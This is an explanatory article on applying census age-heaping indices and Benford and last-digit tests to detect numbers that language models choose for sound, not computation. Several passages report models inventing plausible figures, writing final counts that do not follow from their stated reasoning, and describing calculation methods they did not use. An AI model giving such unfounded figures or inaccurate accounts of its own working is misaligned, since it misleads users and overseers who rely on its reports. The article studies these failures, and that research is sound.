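# Detecting rhetorically chosen numbers in language model answers with heaping and digit tests

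## What is the difference between a counted number and a chosen one?

Language models often state quantities, such as how many rows a table has, what share of reviews are negative, or how sure they are of an answer. Some of these figures come from a count or a calculation. Others have little basis except that they fit the sentence. People produce similar figures when they round their ages on census forms or make up entries in account books, and demographers and auditors use statistical tests to detect this. The tests look for heaping, where reported values pile up on a few numbers (usually round ones) more than the true values would, and for digit preference, a tendency to report some digits more often than the true values warrant. Whether such tests can also detect numbers that a language model chose for their sound depends a good deal on what "chose" means.

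Suppose a user pastes in 212 customer addresses and asks how many are in Germany. The model replies "about 50", or perhaps "37", when the true number might be 44, and nothing suggests that it went through the list. In *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026) ran a simpler version of this test, in which models had to count every item in a list of cities, names or chemicals. In their first trials, more than half of each model's wrong answers were multiples of 10, and for some models nearly all were. If the wrong answers had been spread evenly over the last digits, only about one in ten would have been. The pattern was strong enough that they chose the lengths of their later lists to work around it.

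### Five origins of a number

A number in an answer can be counted, calculated, recalled, estimated or invented. It is counted if the model went through the addresses and tallied the German ones, and calculated if the model derived it from other figures, say by taking 22 percent of 212. A recalled number repeats something from the model's training text, such as the population of Germany. An estimated number is based on evidence that indicates its rough size but not its exact value. For example, if a fifth of the first few dozen addresses are German, the total is probably in the forties. An invented number has no count, calculation or source behind it, even if it happens to be right.

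A computed number comes from counting, calculating or reading a source. A rhetorically chosen number is picked because it sounds right or suits the sentence, when the question called for a count, a calculation or a lookup. The detection problem concerns only rhetorically chosen numbers, so it excludes harmless inventions, such as a model giving a fictional village 412 inhabitants.

In practice these categories overlap, including recall and invention. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a study of the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes one way this happens. By default, a circuit in that model makes it decline questions for lack of information, and a signal that a name is familiar switches the refusal off. If the model recognizes a name but has nothing else stored about it, the refusal can still switch off, and the model then makes up a plausible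 answer. Anthropic's examples concerned people, but the same failure seems plausible when a model is asked for the headcount of a company it knows only by name.

A correct answer also doesn't show where the number came from. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) had 205 models count identical items with tools switched off, and read the reasoning that some of them wrote before answering. One model, given 198 items, stopped its tally at 93 and wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", which was correct. Dai and Fan think the count was available inside the model without written counting. This seems more likely than luck, since the model could have settled on many other numbers near 200.

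Estimates are the hardest case. "About 50" is a good answer to many questions when it is offered as an estimate. If a model replies with a bare "50" when asked for a count, the figure may rest on the same impression of size. It would then be misleading only because the wording doesn't mark it as an estimate.

### How a model produces a number

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. A selection rule picks one token, adds it to the text, and the step repeats. The probabilities come from training on very large amounts of text. The model generates numbers the same way. Depending on the model, "37" may be a single token or a "3" followed by a "7".

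Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computes the probability that a model answers with the integer *n*. With *q* for the probability that the model gives to a token, once it has the prompt and whatever it has written so far, the calculation is

$$P(n) = \sum_{s \in S(n)} q(\text{end} \mid s) \prod_{k=1}^{m} q(s_k \mid s_1 \dots s_{k-1})$$

where *S(n)* is the set of token sequences that spell *n*, and *m* is the number of tokens in the sequence *s*. The product multiplies the probability of each token given the ones before it. The factor in front of it is the probability that the model then stops, and the formula needs it because "3" is also how "37" begins. To take made-up figures: if a model gives "3" a probability of 0.4 as the first digit, gives "7" a probability of 0.5 after that, and then stops with probability 0.9, it answers 37 with probability 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.18 (assuming only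 one spelling is in play).

Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, gave lists of 11 words to Qwen 2.5 32B, an open-weight model. After the leading "1", the model gave "2" a probability of 0.885 as the next digit and "1" a probability of 0.111, so it tended to answer 12. Yet when they trained a simple statistical readout on the internal activity of seven models, it recovered the true count in 85 to 96 percent of the cases where the written number was wrong. This does not prove that the models themselves use that information. Still, a model can apparently hold an accurate count internally and write the wrong number, which complicates the claim that it is "not counting".

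Token-by-token generation allows a count but doesn't require one. When Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, they found two parallel internal paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit, which combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. For the cosine of a large number, the output sometimes described a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence inside the model that one had taken place. Their method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, so failing to find a calculation is weaker evidence than finding one.

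Models can also write out intermediate steps before the answer. This can help, because each partial result becomes text that later steps can use, but the final number may still not come from the steps. Dai and Fan found that in 434 of 697 stretches of written reasoning that ended in a wrong count, the final number did not follow from the written steps.

Counting with a code tool is more dependable. The model writes a short program, a separate process runs it, and the result comes back as text for the model to copy. The execution record, a log of the code run and tools called, then shows whether the claimed count took place. When Ríos-García and colleagues gave models a Python tool and told them to count with it, accuracy rose but was still not perfect, even though the task takes one line of code.

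Training also affects how a model chooses numbers. A base model is trained only to continue text, so it may well follow a question with another question. An instruction-tuned model, the kind people chat with, is a base model trained further to follow instructions. Ansari compared 15 pairs of base and tuned models on requests for a random number, and in all 15 the tuned model spread its choices less evenly than its base version.

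### Two ways of sounding right

Fifty sounds right in a sentence about a general impression because it is round and implies little precision. Thirty-seven can also sound right, because nobody rounds to 37 and so it looks like the result of a count.

People respond to this kind of precision. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes a price-guessing game in which volunteers took suggestions from an audience and preferred advisers who said $63 to those who said $60. Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, found that a figure such as $29.75 influenced people's later estimates more than $30 did. The effect disappeared when they presented the figure as the output of an automated procedure. A chatbot's reply is automated but reads like conversation, so their experiments don't show whether a precise figure in one would have this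 extra influence.

People also favour unrounded numbers when they choose freely. The psychologists Kubovy and Psotka, whose work Ansari reviews, asked passersby for the first number between 0 and 9 that came to mind. Across their survey and earlier ones, 28.4 percent of 1,770 people chose 7. A similar share chose 27 when asked for a number between 20 and 29, but only 15.5 percent chose 77 when asked for one between 70 and 79. Kubovy and Psotka suggest that people try to give an answer that looks spontaneous, and 77 looks trite. Language models also give some unrounded numbers unusually often, including 37 and 73.

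A preference for round numbers and a preference for non-round ones like 37 can cancel out in a statistical test. Suppose that none of 100 answers was computed. Fifty are loose impressions, and 20 of those are multiples of 5. The other fifty are non-round numbers like 37, and none of them is a multiple of 5. In total, 20 of the 100 answers are multiples of 5, which is the share that evenly spread true values would give, so a heaping test on all 100 would find no excess.

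### When a round number is honest

Careful speakers round too. *Rounding and magnitude* (Winter, Woodin and Lorson, 2024) points out that "There were 200 people at the meeting" is acceptable if the exact count was 197 or 204. Linguists use the term "pragmatic halo" for the range of values that a number may represent. This range is wide for "200", but "197" has almost no halo.

Krifka, in *Approximate Interpretations of Number Words*, shows that listeners can have reason to hear round numbers as approximate without a general preference for vague readings, provided speakers favour number words that are short or that mark prominent points on a scale. Suppose there are ten crowds, one of each size from 95 to 104, and two people describe each crowd, one giving the exact figure and the other rounding to the nearest ten. Exact and rounded descriptions are equally common, but "one hundred" comes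 up eleven times, ten of them from the person who rounds, while "ninety-seven" comes up once, from the person who counts. A listener therefore has good reason to take "one hundred" as approximate and "ninety-seven" as exact.

Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, give several reasons for rounding. The exact figure may be unknown, or irrelevant, or so fussy as to seem pedantic. Rounding can also be tactical. A university ranked sixth gains by calling itself "top ten", because "top six" gives the rank away. (That "ten" is true and still picked for effect, which is a warning against treating every number with a rhetorical purpose as a false one.)

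They also measured how often round numbers occur, using more than 1.7 million numbers from the British National Corpus, a collection of 100 million words of British English compiled between 1991 and 1994.

| Round number | Occurrences | Next number down | Next number up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14,819 | 881 | 429 |
| 1,000 | 6,975 | 182 | 54 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,778 | 13 | 9 |

One hundred is about 17 times as common as 99, a thousand 38 times as common as 999, and a million nearly 370 times as common as 999,999. Winter and colleagues found the same pattern in two large corpora, where round numbers are more over-represented at larger magnitudes. They also note that a 1,000-piece jigsaw puzzle may contain 1,024 pieces, whereas a 50-piece puzzle more often contains exactly 50.

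Roundness also comes in degrees. Woodin and colleagues modelled the frequency of every whole number up to a million, allowing for size. With other properties held fixed, being one digit followed by zeros (30, 400, 7,000) multiplied a number's expected frequency by about 86 (a coefficient of 4.46 on a natural-log scale). Being a multiple of 10 multiplied it by about 12. Being a multiple of 5 added almost nothing by itself (the coefficient was 0.06, and its interval included zero), so by this evidence 70,515 is hardly a round number. "Round" therefore has to mean a multiple of 5 or 10 among small numbers and a number with few non-zero digits among large ones.

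Corpus frequencies show how often round numbers appear in ordinary text, but not how many of them were rounded. The true quantities behind those 14,819 hundreds are unknown, and many things do come in tens and hundreds. Because models learn from text, a round figure in an answer may reflect how people write rather than carelessness.

Models, though, seem to follow the human convention poorly when they interpret numbers. In *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, Tsvilodub, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) told three models what someone said they had paid for a kettle, a watch or a laptop, and asked how likely various true prices were. People treat a round price as approximate, but the models favoured the exact reading. Those models are now old, but newer ones remain literal in a related test from *CogGym* (2026), in which a buyer says that a new laptop cost $51. People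 put only about 19 percent of their probability on $51 and spread the rest over prices such as $500 and $1,000. Gemini put all of it on $51, and GPT-5.2 about 80 percent. These experiments test how models read numbers, not how they write them, but they give some reason to doubt that a model's "50" means "about 50", which is how a human listener would take it.

### A set of numbers and a single number

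Whether a set of numbers shows digit preference is therefore a separate question from whether the model computed a particular number. The first question is statistical. Answering it requires many figures and some idea of what the true values would look like, and demographers have indices for it. The second question is about whether a specific event, the computation, happened.

Whether a number is round is a poor guide to whether it was counted. If a careful organiser counts every crowd but reports attendance to the nearest hundred, the figures will heap heavily. A count can also happen to be round, as when a list contains exactly 50 German addresses. And nobody can tell from a single 37 that it was invented.

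Suppose 60 of a model's 100 answers are multiples of 5, where true values would give 20. If the model computed half of its answers, about 10 of those would be round, and the other 50 round answers must be ones it picked. A round answer then has a 50 in 60 chance of having been picked. This estimate assumes that every picked number is round and that the model didn't round any computed number before reporting it. Neither assumption is safe, and even if both held, one round answer in six would still be computed. To identify those answers, someone has to check how the model produced each one, using the written working or, better, the execution record.

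## How do demographers measure heaping on round numbers?

Nepal's 2001 census recorded more than three times as many people aged 30 as aged 29 or 31, according to *General assessment of age and sex data*, part of a manual by the International Union for the Scientific Study of Population. Births and deaths don't change that sharply from one year to the next, so many of the people listed as 30 must have been some other age. Demographers call this pattern age heaping.

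*Quantifying Quantitative Literacy* (A'Hearn, Baten and Crayen, 2009) attributes age heaping to people who are unsure of their age. They rarely say so, and instead give a figure that seems plausible to them, which tends to end in 0 or 5. A heaped age is therefore a close human counterpart of a rhetorically chosen number.

*Rethinking age heaping* (A'Hearn, Delfino and Nuvolari, 2022) recounts that nineteenth-century demographers already knew about age heaping because it complicated their mortality tables. The death rate at 30 is the number of deaths at that age divided by the number of people aged 30, so a false surplus of 30-year-olds can make 30 look unusually safe. Heaping later became a measure of census quality in general because, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Table 1c*, which covers censuses from 1985 to 2003, age data usually contain other errors too where people prefer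 ages ending in 0 and 5. An analyst can also see heaping without knowing anyone's true age.

### Whipple's index

The best-known measure carries the name of George Chandler Whipple, although Whipple credited it to the US Census Bureau. It compares the number of people who report an age ending in 0 or 5 with one-fifth of the total, which is what they would make up if all ten last digits were equally common:

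$$W = 500 \times \frac{\text{people reporting 25, 30, 35, \dots, 60}}{\text{people reporting any age from 23 to 62}}$$

*W* is 0 when nobody reports an age that is a multiple of 5, 100 when the expected one-fifth of people do, and 500 when everyone does. Suppose a census lists 400 people between 23 and 62, and 128 of them give an age ending in 0 or 5. That is 48 more than the expected 80, and *W* is 500 × 128/400 = 160.

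The age range from 23 to 62 makes some sense because its 40 ages include each last digit four times. The range also splits into eight groups of five (23 to 27, 28 to 32 and so on), each with a multiple of 5 in the middle. The middle position helps because there are usually fewer people at each successive age. If the true numbers at ages 23 to 27 are 110, 105, 100, 95 and 90, the 25-year-olds are exactly a fifth of the 500 people in the group, because the surplus at the younger ages offsets the shortfall at the older ones. If the groups began at 20, 25 and so on, the multiple of 5 would come first, and the same decline would give *W* = 110 with no misreporting.

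A steady decline therefore does not affect the index, provided it is close to a straight line within each group of five. The range excludes children and old people because other errors, such as exaggerated ages among the old, distort their figures more than digit preference does. Even so, *Evaluation of Age and Sex Distribution Data* (2013), a set of training slides from the UN Statistics Division, calls the choice of 23 to 62 "largely arbitrary".

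Earlier editions of the UN's *Demographic Yearbook* sorted censuses into five bands:

| Band | *W* | Share of ages ending in 0 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Highly accurate | below 105 | below 21% |
| Fairly accurate | 105 to 109.9 | 21 to 22% |
| Approximate | 110 to 124.9 | 22 to 25% |
| Rough | 125 to 174.9 | 25 to 35% |
| Very rough | 175 and above | 35% and above |

The ages of the 400 people in the example would count as rough data. Indian censuses are an extreme case, with a usual *W* of around 300 according to the demographer Bhat, meaning that about 60 percent of the ages end in 0 or 5. The UN still publishes the index, most recently in the UN Statistics Division's *Table 3a* (2023). The IUSSP manual describes the scales of heaping indices as "indicative at best" and recommends simply plotting the number of people at each age, which usually reveals as much. Plotting is useful for any set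 of numbers, though graphs are harder than an index to compare across a hundred censuses.

### Myers' blended index

Whipple's index detects a preference only for ages ending in 0 or 5. Robert Myers published an index in 1940 that covers all ten last digits. Simply comparing each last digit's share with 10 percent would be misleading in a population that thins with age. In the 20 to 29 range, such a population has more people aged 20 than 29, so 0 would be more common than 9 even if everyone reported their age correctly.

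For example, suppose a population in which everyone reports the right age has 100 people aged 20, 99 aged 21, and one fewer at each later age. Among those aged 20 to 29, 10.5 percent have ages ending in 0 and 9.5 percent have ages ending in 9, which looks like a mild preference for 0. If the range is 21 to 30 instead, the age ending in 0 is 30, the smallest group, and the share for 0 drops to 9.5 percent.

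Myers solved this by making the table ten times, starting at 20, then 21, and so on up to 29, and adding the ten tables together. Each digit then occupies each position in the run once. In this population, every digit gets 910 of the 9,100 entries in the blended table, or exactly 10 percent.

The index is half the sum of the distances from 10 percent:

$$M = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{d=0}^{9} |s_d - 10|$$

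where *s_d* is the percentage of the blended table that ends in digit *d*. The sum needs halving because each misplaced report shows up twice, as a surplus at one digit and a deficit at another. Now suppose that ten of the people aged 29 and ten of those aged 31 say they are 30. The blended entries for digit 0 rise to 1,090, or 11.98 percent. Those for 9 fall to 810 (8.90 percent) and those for 1 to 830 (9.12 percent), while the other seven digits stay at 10. The distances are 1.98, 1.10 and 0.88, and half their sum is 1.98. In other words, about 2 percent of the blended entries would have to change digit to make the table even. *M* is 0 when there is no preference and 90 when every age ends in the same digit.

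In *Digit Preference*, a set of Princeton course notes, Rodríguez calculates Myers' blended index for the 1990 Philippine census. In the raw data, 12.57 percent of ages ended in 0. After blending, the share was 11.28 percent, so about half of the apparent surplus over 10 percent came from the population's age distribution. The index was 1.93. Rodríguez used ages 0 to 89, but the software Templ describes in *Myers' Blended Index of Age Heaping* uses 23 to 82 by default, so two published values of *M* may not be comparable.

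Another of Rodríguez's examples comes from a Bangladeshi survey of 1975–76, in which mothers reported how many months they had breastfed a child. After blending, 63 percent of the answers were exact multiples of 12, and another 25 percent were odd multiples of 6, such as 18. Rodríguez adapted Myers' index to a cycle of 12 months and got 70.6. Whipple's index would have missed nearly all of this heaping, because only two of the ten multiples of 6 below 60 months (0 and 30) are also multiples of 5. An analyst has to know what unit people were thinking in before deciding which numbers are round.

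### Bachi's index and versions for single digits

Roberto Bachi's index, from the early 1950s, applies Whipple's comparison to each last digit. It shifts the age range so that each digit falls near the middle of its own range, then adds up the favoured digits' excesses over 10 percent. If 16 percent of ages end in 0, 14 percent in 5, and 8.75 percent in each of the other eight digits, the index is 6 + 4 = 10. Myers' formula gives the same result for these shares because surpluses and deficits must balance. The two methods differ only in how they adjust for changes in population size with age.

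Demographers can also calculate a Whipple's index for a single digit. In the UN training slides, the index for the digit 0 is the number of people aged 30, 40, 50 and 60 divided by one-tenth of everyone from 23 to 62. This version comes out slightly too low when there are fewer people at older ages, because the four ages average 45 while the range averages 42.5. In the made-up population above, which loses one person per year of age, it would be 97 instead of 100, although nobody avoids the digit 0.

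Modified versions avoid this by comparing each age only with its neighbours. For example, they compare the number of people aged 30 with a fifth of the number aged 28 to 32. *Quality of reported ages* (2023), a working paper from the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research, builds on a 2007 index by Spoorenberg that adds up the deviations for all ten digits. Such versions would detect language models' tendency to pick 37 and 73, which only lowers the ordinary Whipple's index.

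### The ABCC index and the round-number excess

Economic historians want to know how well people in the past could handle numbers, and for most periods they have no test scores. A’Hearn, Baten and Crayen proposed using age heaping as a substitute and rescaled Whipple's index so that a higher value is better. Their measure, the ABCC index, is

$$\text{ABCC} = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{W - 100}{400}\right)$$

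and they set it to 100 whenever *W* is below 100. They interpret it as the percentage of people who report their age correctly.

That interpretation depends on a simple model of behaviour. Suppose a fraction *b* of people always give a multiple of 5, and everyone else gives their true age, which is a multiple of 5 one time in five. The total share of multiples of 5, *p*, is then *b* + 0.20(1 − *b*). Since *W* = 500*p*, solving for *b* gives

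$$b = \frac{p - 0.20}{0.80} = \frac{W - 100}{400}$$

This is the round-number excess, which a study of investment advice from language models also uses. It is 0 when there is no excess and 1 when every value is a multiple of 5. When *W* is at least 100, the ABCC index is 100(1 − *b*). Baten's *Research Internship Human Capital and Numeracy* gives student interns an equivalent but shorter formula, 125 − 125*p*.

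In the example with 128 round ages among 400, *p* is 0.32, *b* is 0.15 and the ABCC index is 85. According to the model, 60 people always round and 340 give their true age. Of those 340, 68 happen to have an age ending in 0 or 5, and 60 + 68 = 128. (The share of correct ages would actually be a little above 85 percent. If the 60 round to the nearest multiple of 5, about 12 of them will be right by luck.)

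The UN's bands are strict, since "very rough" begins at *b* = 0.19, when fewer than one person in five is rounding. The model in the earlier example, with 60 round answers in 100, has *b* = 0.5.

As in that example, *b* equals the share of picked numbers only if every picked number is round and nobody rounds a computed one. If half of the picked numbers were round, 128 round values among 400 would mean that 40 percent of the values were picked, not 15 percent. When some picked numbers aren't round, *b* is a minimum for the share of picked numbers, as long as nobody rounds a computed one.

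Myers' index, *M*, equals 80*b* if the population has no slope and 0 and 5 are the only digits above 10 percent. In the example, *M* is 12. For India, a *W* of 300 would then correspond to an *M* of about 40, yet Bhat says that Myers' index for Indian censuses is typically over 60. Heaping on other digits could explain part of the gap, but Bhat probably used the full sum of deviations, which can reach 180. Some demographers report this sum without halving it.

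A'Hearn, Baten and Crayen preferred Whipple's index partly because it behaves well in small samples. In their simulations, its average did not depend on sample size, it rose linearly with the amount of heaping, and it varied less than the alternatives. Indices that add up absolute deviations run too high in small samples, because every chance deviation increases the total. With 100 reports and no digit preference, the unblended form of Myers' index averages about 12, as much as the real heaping in the example produces.

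### Heaping without ignorance, and errors without heaping

Age heaping is somewhat more common among people with less education. A'Hearn, Baten and Crayen examined nearly 650,000 people from the US censuses of 1850, 1870 and 1900. Multiples of 5 made up 29.2 percent of the ages, a *W* of 146. People who could read and write were about 4 percentage points less likely than others to report a multiple of 5. Whether or not they could read, people were also about 2 points less likely to report one for each 10-point increase in the literacy rate of their birth region.

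A'Hearn later became more cautious about treating heaping as a measure of numeracy. A'Hearn, Delfino and Nuvolari found that education explained little of the variation in heaping in nineteenth-century Italian censuses. They argue that heaping usually reflects how modern a society's institutions and culture are, more than how good its members are with numbers. People learn their ages when schools, armies and registrars keep asking for them.

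Their best counterexample is China, where ages in the censuses from 1953 to 1982 were remarkably accurate, even among rural people who mostly could not read. The geographers Jowett and Li attributed this to the habit of naming years after the animals of the zodiac, which made a birth year easy to remember and let officials work out the age. But in Xinjiang, where literacy was relatively high, ages heaped strongly. Most people there were Uighurs, who attached little importance to birthdays, and Jowett and Li concluded that they "neither know, nor care, how old they are". This lack of interest in their ages implies nothing about their ability to do arithmetic.

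Sometimes the person recording an age is the one who rounds it. Research on Indian censuses around 1900 attributes most of the heaping to enumerators, who guessed people's ages by looking at them. A language model could similarly write "200" when a tool returns 197. People may also misstate their ages for social reasons. The historian Fischer found that nineteenth-century Americans became more inclined to say 39 rather than 40 as youth gained prestige. A false 39 lowers Whipple's index, which can make a census look more accurate than it is.

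*Average age ratio method and age heaping in Chinese censuses* notes that mistakes by enumerators and registration offices are often systematic and so may not produce heaping. For example, if every age in a census were two years too high, the last digits would be spread about as evenly as if the ages were correct. Statistical offices can also smooth their tables before publication, which removes the heaps but not necessarily the mistakes.

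Calculation can hide a round number too. If people round their year of birth to 1960 or 1965, a census in 2001 will record them as 41 or 36. The heaps then fall on ages ending in 1 and 6, and *W* drops below 100. In the earlier example of 212 addresses, a model could likewise pick 50 as the number of German addresses, subtract it from the total, and report 162 addresses from elsewhere, which would look like an actual count.

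### Where the indices stop working

Ages suit these methods unusually well because the true number of people at each age depends on past births, deaths and migration, which mostly change gradually. Zelnik, in *Age Heaping in the United States Census*, separates heaping, where people prefer one age to another, from counting errors, where enumerators miss people or count them twice. Either can give a census the wrong number of people at some age.

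The quantities in a model's answers may not have a smooth distribution. If researchers test a model on lists of 10, 20 and 50 items, a model that counts perfectly will have a *W* of 500. The comparison with one-fifth makes sense only when about one-fifth of the true values are multiples of 5. Where the true values are known, comparing the answers with them directly is safer.

The range should also be wide and contain each last digit equally often. From 20 to 60, for example, 9 of the 41 whole numbers are multiples of 5, so evenly spread values already give a *W* of 110.

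The reports must also be numerous and independent of one another. A census collects answers from many households. If someone asks the same model the same question a hundred times, it may answer "50" every time, giving a *W* of 500, or "37" every time, giving a *W* of 0. In either case, the hundred answers amount to little more than one observation.

*W* can be misleading for counts below about 20 even when those conditions hold. Only one of the numbers from 1 to 9 is a multiple of 5, so accurate counts spread evenly over them would give a *W* of 56, which looks like strong avoidance of multiples of 5. People also heap small numbers differently. A’Hearn, Baten and Crayen report that children's ages often heap on even numbers, and young people's ages in the Nepalese census heaped at 8, 12 and 18. For small counts, it makes more sense to look at each value separately.

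A heaping index for percentages also depends on the size of the groups behind them. If a table has 20 rows, every possible percentage of its rows is a multiple of 5, so *W* is 500 even without rounding. If it has 7 rows, the possible values to the nearest whole number are 0, 14, 29, 43, 57, 71, 86 and 100, and only 0 and 100 are multiples of 5. The index is therefore reliable only when the groups are large or vary widely in size. True percentages can also bunch near 0 or 100, where a straight-line decline is a poor approximation.

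For figures in the thousands, the last digit carries too little information. Whipple's index treats 12,000, 12,400 and 12,370 alike, since all three are multiples of 5. Counting non-zero digits separates them, but no equivalent of the one-fifth rule gives the share of figures that should have only two. An analyst could instead drop the final zeros and apply the index to what remains, treating 23,000 as 23, but the one-fifth rule may not hold there, because the first digits of many real quantities are far from evenly spread.

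## What can Benford's law and last-digit tests show?

In many collections of real figures, such as river lengths or country populations, about 30 percent of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent begin with 9. The astronomer Simon Newcomb described this pattern in 1881, but it is named after the physicist Frank Benford, who documented it in the 1930s with some 20,000 numbers. Auditors compare accounts with Benford's law because people who make up figures may not know how common low leading digits should be. Other investigators look at the last digits of long numbers, where each digit should appear about equally often.

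### Why low leading digits are common

Benford's law describes numbers spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, as the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *Benford’s Law and election outcomes* (2006) puts it. On such a scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the stretch from 1 to 10 is as long as the stretch from 10 to 100. Going from 1 to 2 means doubling, which takes up 30.1 percent of the distance from 1 to 10. Going from 9 to 10 is a rise of only 11 percent and takes up 4.6 percent of it. The same proportions recur between 10 and 100, and again between 100 and 1,000. If a value is equally likely to fall anywhere along the scale, the probability that it begins with *d* is therefore

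$$P(d) = \log_{10}(d+1) - \log_{10}(d) = \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

*Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud* (Deckert, Myagkov and Ordeshook, 2011) gives the example of a $100 investment that doubles in value every year. It takes about 40 months to reach $1,000. Its value begins with 1 for the first 12 months, with 2 for the next 7, and with 9 for less than 2 months at the end.

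The law also covers later digits. The probability that the second digit is 0, for example, is the sum of the probabilities that a number begins with 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90. Eckhartt and Ruxton (2023), in *Investigating and preventing scientific misconduct using Benford’s Law*, list the expected shares by position:

| Digit | Leading digit | Second digit | Fourth digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 12.0% | 10.02% |
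| 1 | 30.1% | 11.4% | 10.01% |
| 2 | 17.6% | 10.9% | 10.01% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 10.4% | 10.01% |
| 4 | 9.7% | 10.0% | 10.00% |
| 5 | 7.9% | 9.7% | 10.00% |
| 6 | 6.7% | 9.3% | 9.99% |
| 7 | 5.8% | 9.0% | 9.99% |
| 8 | 5.1% | 8.8% | 9.99% |
| 9 | 4.6% | 8.5% | 9.98% |

### When the law should hold

Eckhartt and Ruxton expect data to follow Benford's law when the values span several orders of magnitude and include many small values and a few very large ones. Figures calculated by multiplying other figures, such as a price times a quantity, also tend to fit. The unit shouldn't matter, so if river lengths in miles follow the law, the same lengths in kilometres should too.

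Benford's law fails when the values fall within a narrow range. Nearly all adult heights in centimetres begin with 1, and no age from 23 to 62 does. Percentages and scores out of 100 have a fixed maximum and often bunch together, so we have no reason to expect 30 percent of them to begin with 1. Small counts, such as the number of children in a family, also span too narrow a range. Many of the figures people ask language models for are of these kinds, including a model's stated confidence.

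Eckhartt and Ruxton advise analysts to decide whether Benford's law should apply before testing the data, and to run the same test on similar data that nobody suspects. Otherwise, an analyst may mistake an ordinary feature of the data for a sign of fabrication.

### Why last digits even out

Last-digit tests need weaker assumptions than Benford tests. If a candidate might win anywhere from 150 to 400 votes at a polling station, 273 votes are about as likely as 274. The probability may fall slightly between 270 and 279, which favours lower last digits, but it rises somewhere below that range, which favours higher ones, and the two effects offset each other.

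Beber and Scacco (2012), in *What the Numbers Say*, prove that last digits are equally common if the distribution is close to a straight line over each stretch of ten numbers and tails off at both ends. An analyst doesn't need to know the distribution's overall shape. In their simulations with eight types of distribution, last digits were uneven only when the standard deviation was below about 10, values piled up at a fixed maximum, or many of the counts were very small.

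### How large is the departure?

The usual measure of how far digits depart from their expected shares is chi-square:

$$\chi^2 = N \sum_d \frac{(h_d - p_d)^2}{p_d}$$

Here *N* is the number of figures, *h_d* is the observed share of digit *d*, and *p_d* is the expected share. If the expected shares are right, chi-square for last digits averages 9 and exceeds 16.9 5 percent of the time. For leading digits, the average is 8 and the 5 percent cut-off is 15.5.

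Because the formula multiplies by *N*, the result depends heavily on sample size. Suppose 20 percent of a set of figures end in 0, twice the expected share, and the other nine digits are equally common. Chi-square is 11.1 for 100 figures, which is not significant, but 22.2 for 200 figures, which is. If instead only 10.5 percent of 100,000 figures end in 0, chi-square is 27.8, so this trivial excess looks like stronger evidence than the doubled share did.

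The mean absolute deviation (MAD) is the average gap between observed and expected shares, and its formula doesn't multiply by *N*. For leading digits, analysts often use cut-offs from the accounting researcher Mark Nigrini:

| MAD | Verdict |
|---|---|
| below 0.006 | close conformity |
| 0.006 to 0.012 | acceptable conformity |
| 0.012 to 0.015 | marginally acceptable |
| above 0.015 | nonconformity |

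Fixed cut-offs for the mean absolute deviation (MAD) from Benford's law can mislead, because chance alone produces larger deviations in small samples. *How Much Is Too Much?* (Cano-Rodríguez, 2025) reports simulations in which samples of 100 numbers, 99 percent of them drawn from a Benford distribution, had an average MAD of 0.0235, well into the nonconforming range. With several thousand numbers, a sample could be one-fifth non-Benford and still be classed as acceptable.

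Cano-Rodríguez proposes a different scale, the equivalent contamination proportion (ECP). It is the share of a perfect Benford sample, of the same size as the real one, that someone would have to replace with other numbers to produce the observed departure on average. If the replacements have evenly spread leading digits, and *f* is the share replaced, the expected chi-square works out at about

$$8 + 3.6f + 0.4(N-1)f^2$$

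The ECP is the value of *f* at which this expected chi-square equals the observed one. A chi-square of 14 from 100 numbers is not significant, yet it corresponds to an ECP of 34.6 percent. With a million numbers, replacing 0.43 percent of them raises the expected chi-square to the cut-off.

The ECP measures how far a sample departs from Benford's law, but it is easily misread as the share of fake numbers. In a small sample, much of the departure can be due to chance. A chi-square of 10 from 100 numbers gives an ECP of about 18 percent, but more than a quarter of genuine Benford samples have a chi-square at least that high. Real data can also depart from the law without being faked. Cano-Rodríguez calculated the ECP for 20 of Benford's own data sets, and for the specific heats of materials it was about 41 to 44 percent by most of the measures tried.

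### Invented research data

In experiments, people are poor at making up random digits. Beber and Scacco describe a study in which 458 students each wrote 25 digits that were meant to be random. Seventy percent of them never wrote the same digit twice in a row, which would happen only 8 percent of the time with randomly generated digits. The students also favoured 1, 2 and 3. In another experiment, scientific training made no difference to how well participants invented random numbers.

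Real misconduct cases have shown similar signs. Beber and Scacco review three investigations by the US Office of Research Integrity in which the researcher admitted wrongdoing. In each case, the last digits were unevenly distributed in the suspect data but not in the unsuspected data. The cases are useful because the fabrication was confirmed, but they don't show how often fabricated data would pass a last-digit test.

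Eckhartt and Ruxton used Benford's law to test times reported in two retracted papers on spider behaviour, such as how long an animal took to become active again. For comparison, they chose three similar papers that had raised no known concerns and were about other animals. The ECPs below come from applying the formula above to their results.

| Data set | Figures | Chi-square, leading digit | ECP, leading digit | Chi-square, second digit |
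|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retracted paper 1 | 1,063 | 251.1 | 75% | 83.1 |
| Retracted paper 2 | 1,436 | 297.1 | 71% | 60.9 |
| Comparison 1 | 164 | 18.9 | 38% | 9.5 |
| Comparison 2 | 316 | 8.4 | 4% | 11.3 |
| Comparison 3 | 106 | 9.1 | 12% | 16.1 |

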